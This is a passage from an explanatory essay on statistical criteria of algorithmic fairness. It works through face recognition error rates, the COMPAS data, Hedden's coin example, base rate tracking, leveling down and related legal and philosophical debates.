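When groups have equal shares of impostors, the rule keeps their tables very close, although the reliability of a rejection (NPV) still differs by 5 points. A one-percentage-point difference in the share of impostors moves the table about seven times as far as the full 25 percent allowance does, and it changes NPV by 15 points even with identical error rates. Base rates that look nearly equal may therefore not be close enough. They are also hard for an operator to measure, because an impostor who passes the check looks like a genuine applicant.

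The rule limits only how much worse a group can do than the whole population, so two equally large groups could have false match rates of 0.0125 and 0.0075 percent, a ratio of 1.67. Compliance is also hard to verify. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, a test with 100,000 comparisons produces about ten false matches, and chance alone will often change that number by more than 25 percent.

Published tests show much larger differences than the rule allows, but they involve a different task, searching a database for an unknown face. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives one example in which false positive rates were about 200 times as high for East Asian women, and about 19 times as high for West African women, as for Eastern European women. In another example, the rates were no more than three times as high. The results depend partly on who is in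 the database. The database in the first example held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman had 3.4 times as many chances of a false match within her own group. That explains only a small part of a 200-fold difference, but NIST warns that the figures don't carry over to other databases.

For one-to-one checks, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares each algorithm's best and worst error rates across groups and discusses the causes. False rejections depend heavily on photo quality, and bad lighting or a badly placed camera can affect one group more than another. False matches vary between groups even when the photos are excellent, partly because some groups may be underrepresented in the training data. Better cameras can reduce a gap in false rejections, but reducing a gap in false matches usually requires a better algorithm. The NIST guidelines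 require one fixed threshold for everyone, which rules out setting a separate threshold for each group.

An estimate of how harmful an error is in one use of face recognition may be wrong for another. NIST gives the example of a casino that mistakes a visitor for a big spender and offers free hospitality. The same kind of error in live surveillance could get someone thrown out of a stadium or detained.

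For identity checks, a buyer can get most of the benefit of total fairness by demanding equal error rates. Correct decisions burden honest applicants very little, so it is enough for the proportions of false negatives and false positives to match across groups. Equal error rates nearly achieve this if the groups have similar shares of impostors, so the buyer should also ask for any evidence the operator has about impostors in each group.

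### Hiring and pretrial release

The main weakness of the same advice appears in hiring. Makhlouf and colleagues describe an employer with 20 male applicants, 16 of them qualified, and 20 female applicants, two of them qualified. If the employer hires eight of the qualified men and one of the qualified women, the decisions meet equalized odds, but 40 percent of the men are hired and 5 percent of the women. Makhlouf and colleagues warn that such decisions can perpetuate the gap between the groups. If the employer instead hired five men and five women, at least three of the women would be unqualified.

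The advice needs a second condition, that base rates are equal or very nearly so. Without it, the advice favors total fairness here because a difference in acceptance rates is very costly, even though base rates of 80 and 10 percent rule total fairness out.

In pretrial release, the costs are disputed and the base rates differ as well. This table uses ProPublica's uncorrected COMPAS counts, treats each high-risk label as a positive and gives the average cost per defendant:

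| What counts as a cost | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each false positive | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Each false negative | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Each error, with equal weight | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Each error, with false negatives weighted 1.7 times | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Each high-risk label | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The burdens are equal only if a false negative (a missed reoffender) counts 1.7 times as much as a false positive. Victims of crime bear much of the cost of false negatives, so the first and last rows matter most to someone concerned with what defendants suffer.

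Total fairness asks for equal burdens even if the only cost is that of reoffending itself, TP + FN, which is the base rate. No choice of predictions can equalize that cost. A more achievable goal is to equalize only the costs that the algorithm adds or removes compared with some default policy. The default determines which cells matter:

| Default policy | Cells that must match | Criteria that ensure it |
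|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | TP and FP | Statistical parity and equal PPV |
| Flag everybody | FN and TN | Statistical parity and equal NPV |
| Make no mistakes | FN and FP | Overall accuracy equality and treatment equality |

Suppose a court would release everyone without the algorithm, and with it detains only the people it flags. Then only true positives (TP) and false positives (FP) matter, because the algorithm changes nothing for anyone else. If 30 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second would reoffend, the algorithm could correctly flag 15 percent of each group and wrongly flag another 5 percent. The two groups would then bear equal costs from detention, however people weigh justified and unjustified detention. But the algorithm would catch half of the people who go on to reoffend in the first group and three-quarters in the second.

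A court or employer facing unequal base rates can use this table to choose a pair of criteria. The court or employer should first work out what would happen without the algorithm, since that is usually easier to agree on than the four costs.

### What the law asked for in 2026

Neither US nor EU law had a general requirement of total fairness in 2026. The two main categories in US discrimination law are disparate treatment, which means basing a decision on a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and disparate impact, which means that a policy disproportionately harms a protected group. The four-fifths rule, a test for disparate impact, concerns only selection rates. Makhlouf and colleagues noted that no legal framework supported claims based on unequal misclassification rates.

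An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, but the Civil Rights Act still allows job applicants to sue over disparate impact. The act also bars employers from using different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests, which rules out one of the main ways to equalize error rates in hiring. Identical tables don't protect an employer against a claim of disparate treatment if the employer used race or sex to produce them.

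Courts have allowed risk scores in sentencing without requiring equal statistics across groups. *Reprogramming Fairness* (Humerick, 2020) describes *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS. Judges there must explain the other factors behind a sentence, and each COMPAS report must carry a disclaimer about its accuracy and proper use, but neither condition limits differences between groups.

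The EU's AI Act doesn't specify how to measure bias. The NIST guidelines for identity checks come closest to total fairness, but they limit only two error rates.

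## Whether fairness requires identical tables

An algorithm can fall short of total fairness without breaking any law, but whether it wrongs anyone is a separate question. Some philosophers deny that fairness requires any of the five criteria, even when the base rates allow all of them to be met.

### Two rooms of people with coins

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) gives the best-known argument for this view. Each person in an imaginary population is randomly given a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the chance on each label as that person's risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

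Room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. Hedden assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, which gives these results:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| TP, FN, FP, TN (people) | 9, 1, 3, 7 | 6, 4, 4, 6 |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
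| TPR | 90% | 60% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| NPV | 87.5% | 60% |
| FN / FP | 0.33 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |

The base rates are equal, so the impossibility results don't apply. Yet all seven numbers that total fairness compares differ, and the distance D between the tables is 0.20. Thorndike's ratio of people flagged to actual positives also differs, at 1.2 for one group and 1.0 for the other. Of the eleven criteria that Hedden lists, only calibration holds.

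Hedden considers the algorithm perfectly fair because it ignores which room a person is in, uses the one fact that matters, and predicts better than any other rule. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, then fairness doesn't require satisfying that criterion.

The case looks even stronger given what identical tables would require. The coins in room B are so close to 0.5 that no rule based on the labels can be right more than 60 percent of the time, so matching the tables would mean making room A's predictions worse. One way to match room B's table is to predict heads for a random 63 percent of the people with 0.75 coins and a random 30 percent of those with 0.125 coins. This doubles the expected number of mistakes in room A from four to eight and doesn't improve anyone's prediction in room B.

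If the 40 people in the example went into two rooms of 20 at random with their coins, the chance of exactly this split would be about 1 in 138 billion. The argument still holds, because one possible case is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary for fairness. But luck is a poor explanation when large real groups differ this much. Hedden accepts that race, unlike room membership, influences people's circumstances and behavior, and that violating a criterion can be some evidence of unfairness.

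### Predictions based on other people

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept Hedden's conclusion about the rooms but deny that it applies to most predictions about people. A coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas a risk score like COMPAS relies on data about thousands of other defendants, because nobody can measure one defendant's chance of rearrest through repeated trials.

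Viganò and colleagues compare two ways of pricing car insurance. One uses only the driver's own record, and the other uses the accidents of people of a similar age and sex. The second makes drivers pay for what strangers did. Viganò and colleagues regard this as a wrong because people have a claim to be treated as individuals, but they think good enough reasons can outweigh it. An emergency doctor, for example, may rely on statistics about a patient's group to save the patient's life. But such reasons might be enough only if the harm from mistakes falls proportionately on different groups, and equalized odds might be the right measure of that.

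Viganò and colleagues argue only that Hedden hasn't ruled out the possibility that a criterion is necessary for predictions of this kind, not that any particular criterion is necessary. In a later summary with the same title, Hertweck (2023) accepts Hedden's argument and disputes only its relevance to practice.

It is also unclear why equal error rates would be the right response to this wrong. If an insurer overcharges a careful driver because of strangers' accidents, overcharging men and women equally often doesn't help that driver. Viganò and colleagues answer a related objection by pointing out that a condition can help justify an act without removing what is wrong with it. That is possible, but someone still has to show that equalized odds helps justify the act in this way.

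### The same cutoff can produce different tables

The rooms are an extreme case of what economists and statisticians call infra-marginality, an idea that *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) made central to the fairness debate. The paper argues that a decision rule treats groups alike if it applies the same risk cutoff to everyone. The least risky person it flags is then equally risky in every group. Error rates also depend on people far from the cutoff, so they vary with how risk is spread within each group.

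Suppose a court flags anyone whose risk is above 50 percent:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the lower 75% of people | 20% | 10% |
| Risk of the upper 25% of people | 60% | 90% |
| Base rate | 30% | 30% |
| Selection rate | 25% | 25% |
| TP, FN, FP, TN | 0.15, 0.15, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.225, 0.075, 0.025, 0.675 |
| TPR | 50% | 75% |
| FPR | 14% | 4% |
| PPV | 60% | 90% |

The groups have the same base rate, selection rate and cutoff, but the false positive rate is four times as high in group a because it has more people whose cases are hard to call. Equalizing the error rates would mean using different cutoffs or making deliberate mistakes.

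This is a good argument against treating an error-rate gap as proof of bias, but a much weaker defense of the gap itself, because the spread of risk scores depends partly on what the court knows. Groups a and b could have the same underlying risks, with a quarter of each group at 90 percent and the rest at 10 percent, but the court could have worse data on group a. One in eight of the people in group a scored at 20 percent would then really be at 90 percent, as would five in eight of those scored at 60 percent. The scores would still be calibrated and the cutoff would still be the same for everyone, but group a would have more false alarms only because nobody had collected better information about its members.

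In Hedden's example, better data could not bring the tables closer together, because a coin's label contains everything anyone could know about the next toss. With real algorithms it might, so an auditor who finds unequal tables at equal base rates should ask whether it would.

Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that calibration can hide discrimination. A lender could ignore applicants' incomes and credit histories and score them by neighborhood alone. If people of different races in the same neighborhood default at similar rates, the scores will be calibrated by race, even though reliable borrowers in poor neighborhoods can't get loans.

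When base rates differ, even good scores can be expected to produce some gaps. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, studied models in which a higher score always means a higher risk, and the higher the score, the more typical it is of one group relative to the other. Under those conditions, unequal outcome rates guarantee unequal selection rates, error rates and predictive values. An auditor therefore has to ask whether a gap is larger than the difference in risk would produce before treating it as suspicious.

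### What unequal false positive rates mean

Long (2021), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, argues that equal false positive rates are no indication of fairness. A group's false positive rate is an average over its members, so it can change without any change in how the algorithm treats anyone.

In ProPublica's data, COMPAS gave high scores to 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, or 45 percent, compared with 23 percent of white defendants who did not reoffend. Suppose the police had arrested about 1,640 more Black people who posed no danger, and COMPAS had correctly given all of them low scores. These pointless arrests would have lowered the Black false positive rate to 23 percent and closed the gap, but the same 805 people would still have had high scores.

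Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the most developed defense of comparing error rates, though it is more modest than the claim Long attacks. Hellman argues that equal predictive values concern what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how to act. A judge may correctly believe that a high score means the same risk for everyone and still have to decide how many innocent people to detain to catch the guilty. Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. On ProPublica's counts, this ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.49 for white defendants, so mistakes tended to be harsh for Black defendants and lenient for white defendants.

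Hellman treats a difference in this ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfair in itself, so her argument is largely compatible with Long's. The extra arrests in the example would also have lowered the ratio for the Black group, to about 0.84, so an auditor can't interpret the ratio without knowing how people came to be in the data. The ratio can still be worth checking, even though it can differ between groups for reasons other than unfairness.

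*Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* argues that fairness doesn't require calibration either, at least where differing base rates explain its absence. Anyone who accepts all of these arguments must conclude that fairness requires no particular statistic.

### Base rate tracking

Eva (2022) offers a different necessary condition, base rate tracking, which requires the average score minus the base rate to be the same in every group. If two groups reoffend at rates 10 points apart, their average scores should also be 10 points apart. The idea is that an algorithm should treat groups differently only to the extent that they really differ.

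*Reevaluating COMPAS* describes this as an objection to relying on weak calibration, the condition that people with the same score reoffend equally often in every group, whether or not the score matches that rate. A small example shows what weak calibration can miss. Suppose that 50 percent of people who score 0.9 reoffend, and 40 percent of those who score 0.2, in both groups:

| | Group a | Group b |
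|---|---|---|
| Share of people scoring 0.9 | 90% | 10% |
| Share of people scoring 0.2 | 10% | 90% |
| Base rate | 49% | 41% |
| Average score | 0.83 | 0.27 |

Weak calibration holds, but the groups' average scores differ by 56 points while their reoffending rates differ by only 8. A judge who took the scores at face value would be far harsher on group a than the facts justify.

Full calibration, where the score also equals the actual rate, rules this out. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that full calibration implies base rate tracking. Hedden's rooms therefore meet Eva's condition, with an average score and a base rate of 0.5 in each, so the condition gives no reason to call their scores unfair.

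It doesn't reconcile the older criteria either. Let F⁺ be the average score of a group's actual negatives, and F⁻ the average amount by which the scores of its actual positives fall short of 1. Then

average score − p = F⁺ − p × (F⁺ + F⁻)

Equalized odds for scores requires F⁺ and F⁻ to be the same in both groups. If base rate tracking also holds, the base rates must be equal unless prediction is perfect, with F⁺ and F⁻ both zero. Stewart and colleagues prove the same result for ratios in place of differences. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) weaken calibration in another way, to a condition they call spanning, which can hold together with equalized odds in less trivial cases.

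For yes-or-no predictions, the average score is the selection rate q, so base rate tracking compares q − p, which equals FP − FN, across groups. Total fairness guarantees that this difference is the same for every group. The rooms pass the version for scores but fail this one, because the difference is 10 points in room A and zero in room B. COMPAS also fails it, because the share of Black defendants it flagged was 7 points above the share who reoffended, while for white defendants it was 5 points below. But a cutoff need not flag as many people as will reoffend, and in the rooms the mismatch seems harmless, so Eva's condition is more plausible for scores than for decisions.

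### Predictions and allocations

Perhaps the criteria conflict because they test different things. *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* (Beigang, 2022) separates a prediction from the decision based on it. A prediction should be free of systematic error about a group, and equalized odds is one way to test that. A decision should distribute a benefit or burden according to the right principle of justice, which depends on what is being distributed. Statistical parity makes sense only as a test of decisions.

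Two small examples show the difference. In the first, an algorithm predicts crime from people's neighborhoods alone. Two of four white people and two of four non-white people commit crimes, but the algorithm flags one white person and three non-white people, missing a white offender and flagging an innocent non-white person. The predictions are at fault, so the remedy is to improve them rather than change the decision rule.

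In the second example, a university uses an algorithm to predict which applicants will succeed and admits those applicants. All the predictions are correct. The university admits two of four students without dyslexia and one of four with it. If dyslexia should not affect anyone's chance of admission, the decisions are unfair even though the predictions are correct. Beigang suggests using a different cutoff for dyslexic students.

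On this view, total fairness is a confused demand because it applies tests for predictions and tests for allocations to the same table. A university could test its predictions for equalized odds and its admissions for equal rates, and pass both even when base rates differ between groups.

Separating predictions from decisions is useful in an audit, but it mostly moves the conflict elsewhere. To equalize admission rates, the university has to admit another dyslexic student, who will fail. All the admitted students without dyslexia then succeed, compared with half of those with it. Beigang would say that only a prediction can be a false positive, not a decision, but that distinction may not matter to the student who drops out with a debt.

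The separation also doesn't answer Hedden. The predictions in the two rooms fail equalized odds, so they are unfair if that is the right test of a fair prediction. The dispute is over which test of bias is correct, and Beigang leaves that open.

Other writers disagree about whether a prediction can itself be unfair. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, argue that fairness concerns the consequences of decisions, so testing the model alone cannot establish it. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that models should be judged by a separate standard, "predictive justice", which engineers are responsible for meeting whatever policymakers do with the output.

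### Identical tables and a wronged applicant

So far the question has been whether an algorithm can be fair without identical tables. It can also be unfair with them. In the hiring example mentioned earlier, where Makhlouf and colleagues gave five women and five men identical tables, these two applicants stand out:

| | Education level | Years of experience | Qualified | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
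| Female 4 | 12 | 8 | Yes | Rejected |
| Male 3 | 11 | 8 | Yes | Accepted |

The algorithm also accepted two unqualified women, each with an education level of 8 and two years of experience. Female 4 can complain that she did worse than a man with a slightly weaker record, and that she deserved the job whatever happened to anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Algorithmic Fairness* calls the first kind of complaint comparative and the second non-comparative. Total fairness compares only groups, so it captures neither complaint.

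Correcting the mistake of rejecting Female 4 would break total fairness. If the employer accepted her and changed nothing else, the women's TPR would rise to 100 percent while the men's stayed at 50 percent. To make the rates equal again by correcting mistakes, the employer would also have to accept Male 2, the qualified man the algorithm rejected. Under total fairness, the wrong of rejecting Male 2 therefore offsets the wrong of rejecting Female 4.

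A test of individual fairness does detect the problem. It requires that the difference between two people's predictions be no larger than the difference between the people. For applicants, one measure that Makhlouf and colleagues suggest is the average of the gaps in education and experience, each as a fraction of the largest gap in the data. Female 4 and Male 3 differ by one-sixth of the range in education and not at all in experience, so the distance between them is 0.08. Their decisions are opposite, so the distance between the decisions is 1, which is more than the test allows. Choosing the measure is difficult because someone has to decide how many years of experience are worth a level of education.

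Eva thinks critics give up on group criteria too quickly. *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* argues that group criteria are at least as good at diagnosing bias as individual criteria, and that base rate tracking avoids some conceptual problems with the individual test. Finer groups can help. Among the three applicants with at least eight years of experience, the algorithm accepted one of two women and the only man. But three people are too few to support any statistical conclusion, and Female 4's complaint does not depend on one.

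### Making one group worse off

If an algorithm works better for one group, the easiest way to get identical tables is often to make it work worse for that group, as the coin tosses in the earlier construction did. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many fairness methods do this in practice. The philosopher Derek Parfit had called the general problem the leveling-down objection. If equality is valuable in itself, blinding the sighted would improve things in one respect, which many people find absurd.

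The objection to requiring identical tables is hardest to answer in medicine. Suppose a screening test catches 90 percent of cancers in one group and 70 percent in another. Lowering the first group's rate to 70 percent would make the rates equal, but the test would miss 20 more of every 100 cancers in that group without saving anyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell prefer a minimum standard for every group. If the minimum were 80 percent, the hospital would have to improve detection in the second group and could leave the first alone. But if it improved detection by lowering the second group's cutoff, more healthy people in that group would get false alarms, and the tables would still differ.

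Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) raise a related objection in *Designing equitable algorithms*, arguing that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for people in marginalized groups and can even leave every group worse off.

An egalitarian can reply that equality is only one value among several. Leveling down may be better in one respect and still be wrong overall, so egalitarians don't have to recommend missing cancers. A second reply applies to public institutions. If a court makes far more mistakes about one group, members of that group may reasonably feel that the court takes less care over their liberty. That is a harm in itself, and treating the other group better doesn't offset it.

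The second reply has some force, but it supports equal effort to get decisions right more than equal results. A court that deliberately makes mistakes about one group to match its mistakes about another doesn't treat anyone with more care. The best argument for temporary leveling down is that it creates an incentive to improve the worse predictions, as Hardt and colleagues pointed out. An operator who accepts that argument should set a deadline for the improvement so that the loss doesn't become permanent.

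### When the base rate is the injustice

All of these arguments take the base rates as given. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, objects to this. If one group has a higher rate of arrest or loan default because of past discrimination, poverty or poor schools, even a perfectly accurate algorithm will pass on the effects of those disadvantages. Choosing which error rates or predictive values to equalize only determines how it does so.

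Green proposes looking beyond the moment of decision, by reducing the social inequalities that make the groups' outcomes differ and by reducing how much depends on the decision, so that a high score does less damage. The second approach can help even if the predictions and confusion tables stay the same. In Chouldechova's sentencing example, if a high-risk label added six months in prison instead of a year, the racial gap among defendants who would not reoffend would fall from about 2.6 months to 1.3.

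Hedden agrees with much of this but maintains that the algorithm itself can still be fair. He compares such an algorithm to congestion pricing, which reduces traffic but costs poor drivers a larger share of their income. A city could exempt them and weaken the scheme, or keep the scheme and cut their taxes. Similarly, a government could leave a risk score alone and address injustice through reparations, criminal justice reform or different cutoffs for different groups. Hedden admits that the people who build or buy an algorithm usually can't take most of these measures. He thinks they should sometimes modify or abandon a fair algorithm because of the harm it does.

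Total fairness is a poor measure of social justice, though it may look attractive from Green's point of view because an algorithm can't achieve it until the base rates are equal. Men commit more violent crime than women, and few people would call that difference an injustice to men. Two groups can also have equal base rates because both are badly off. Whether a gap is unjust depends on its causes, which a confusion table doesn't show, and biased records can distort the measured gap.

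### Keeping criteria that conflict

The last position is that the criteria conflict but should all be kept. *Embracing Contradiction*, a 2025 position paper by Dai and Xiao, argues that each criterion expresses a view of fairness that some people hold, so dropping one leaves those people unrepresented. They draw on Isaiah Berlin's claim that real values can be irreconcilable without being any less valid. They also argue that a concept like fairness has no single definition, so several measures capture more of it than one could. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly describes fairness, justice and equality as essentially contested concepts, which people may agree on in the abstract but disagree about in practice.

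Dai and Xiao also make a technical argument that training a model on conflicting goals prevents it from exploiting the weaknesses of any one goal. Some of their evidence comes from image recognition, where a method for handling conflicts between two tasks improved performance on both. That result is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about whether adding a fourth or fifth fairness criterion helps.

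Their moral argument also assumes that criteria such as equal false positive rates bear on fairness, which Hedden and Long deny. If Hedden and Long are right, the fact that many people want equal false positive rates is a reason to explain their mistake rather than to equalize the rates. Including a criterion can also force a classifier to make more errors. Dai and Xiao cite a theorem by Zhao and Gordon which shows that, under statistical parity, the two groups' overall error rates must add up to at least the gap in base rates. A group's selection rate can differ from its base rate only through errors, so a shared selection rate requires enough errors to cover the whole gap. For men and women in the Adult income data, the two error rates would have to add up to at least 19.5 percentage points.

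The proposal is a good way to audit, though. Dai and Xiao want developers to report each measure separately, say whose view of fairness it represents, and set limits on how far it may deviate. An auditor can do this without first settling whether Hedden is right. A large gap in false positive rates is a reason to check data quality, a gap in average scores beyond the gap in base rates is a reason to check calibration, and a gap in selection rates is a reason to ask who should get the benefit. The auditor may find that the gaps are justified, as they are for the people in the two rooms.
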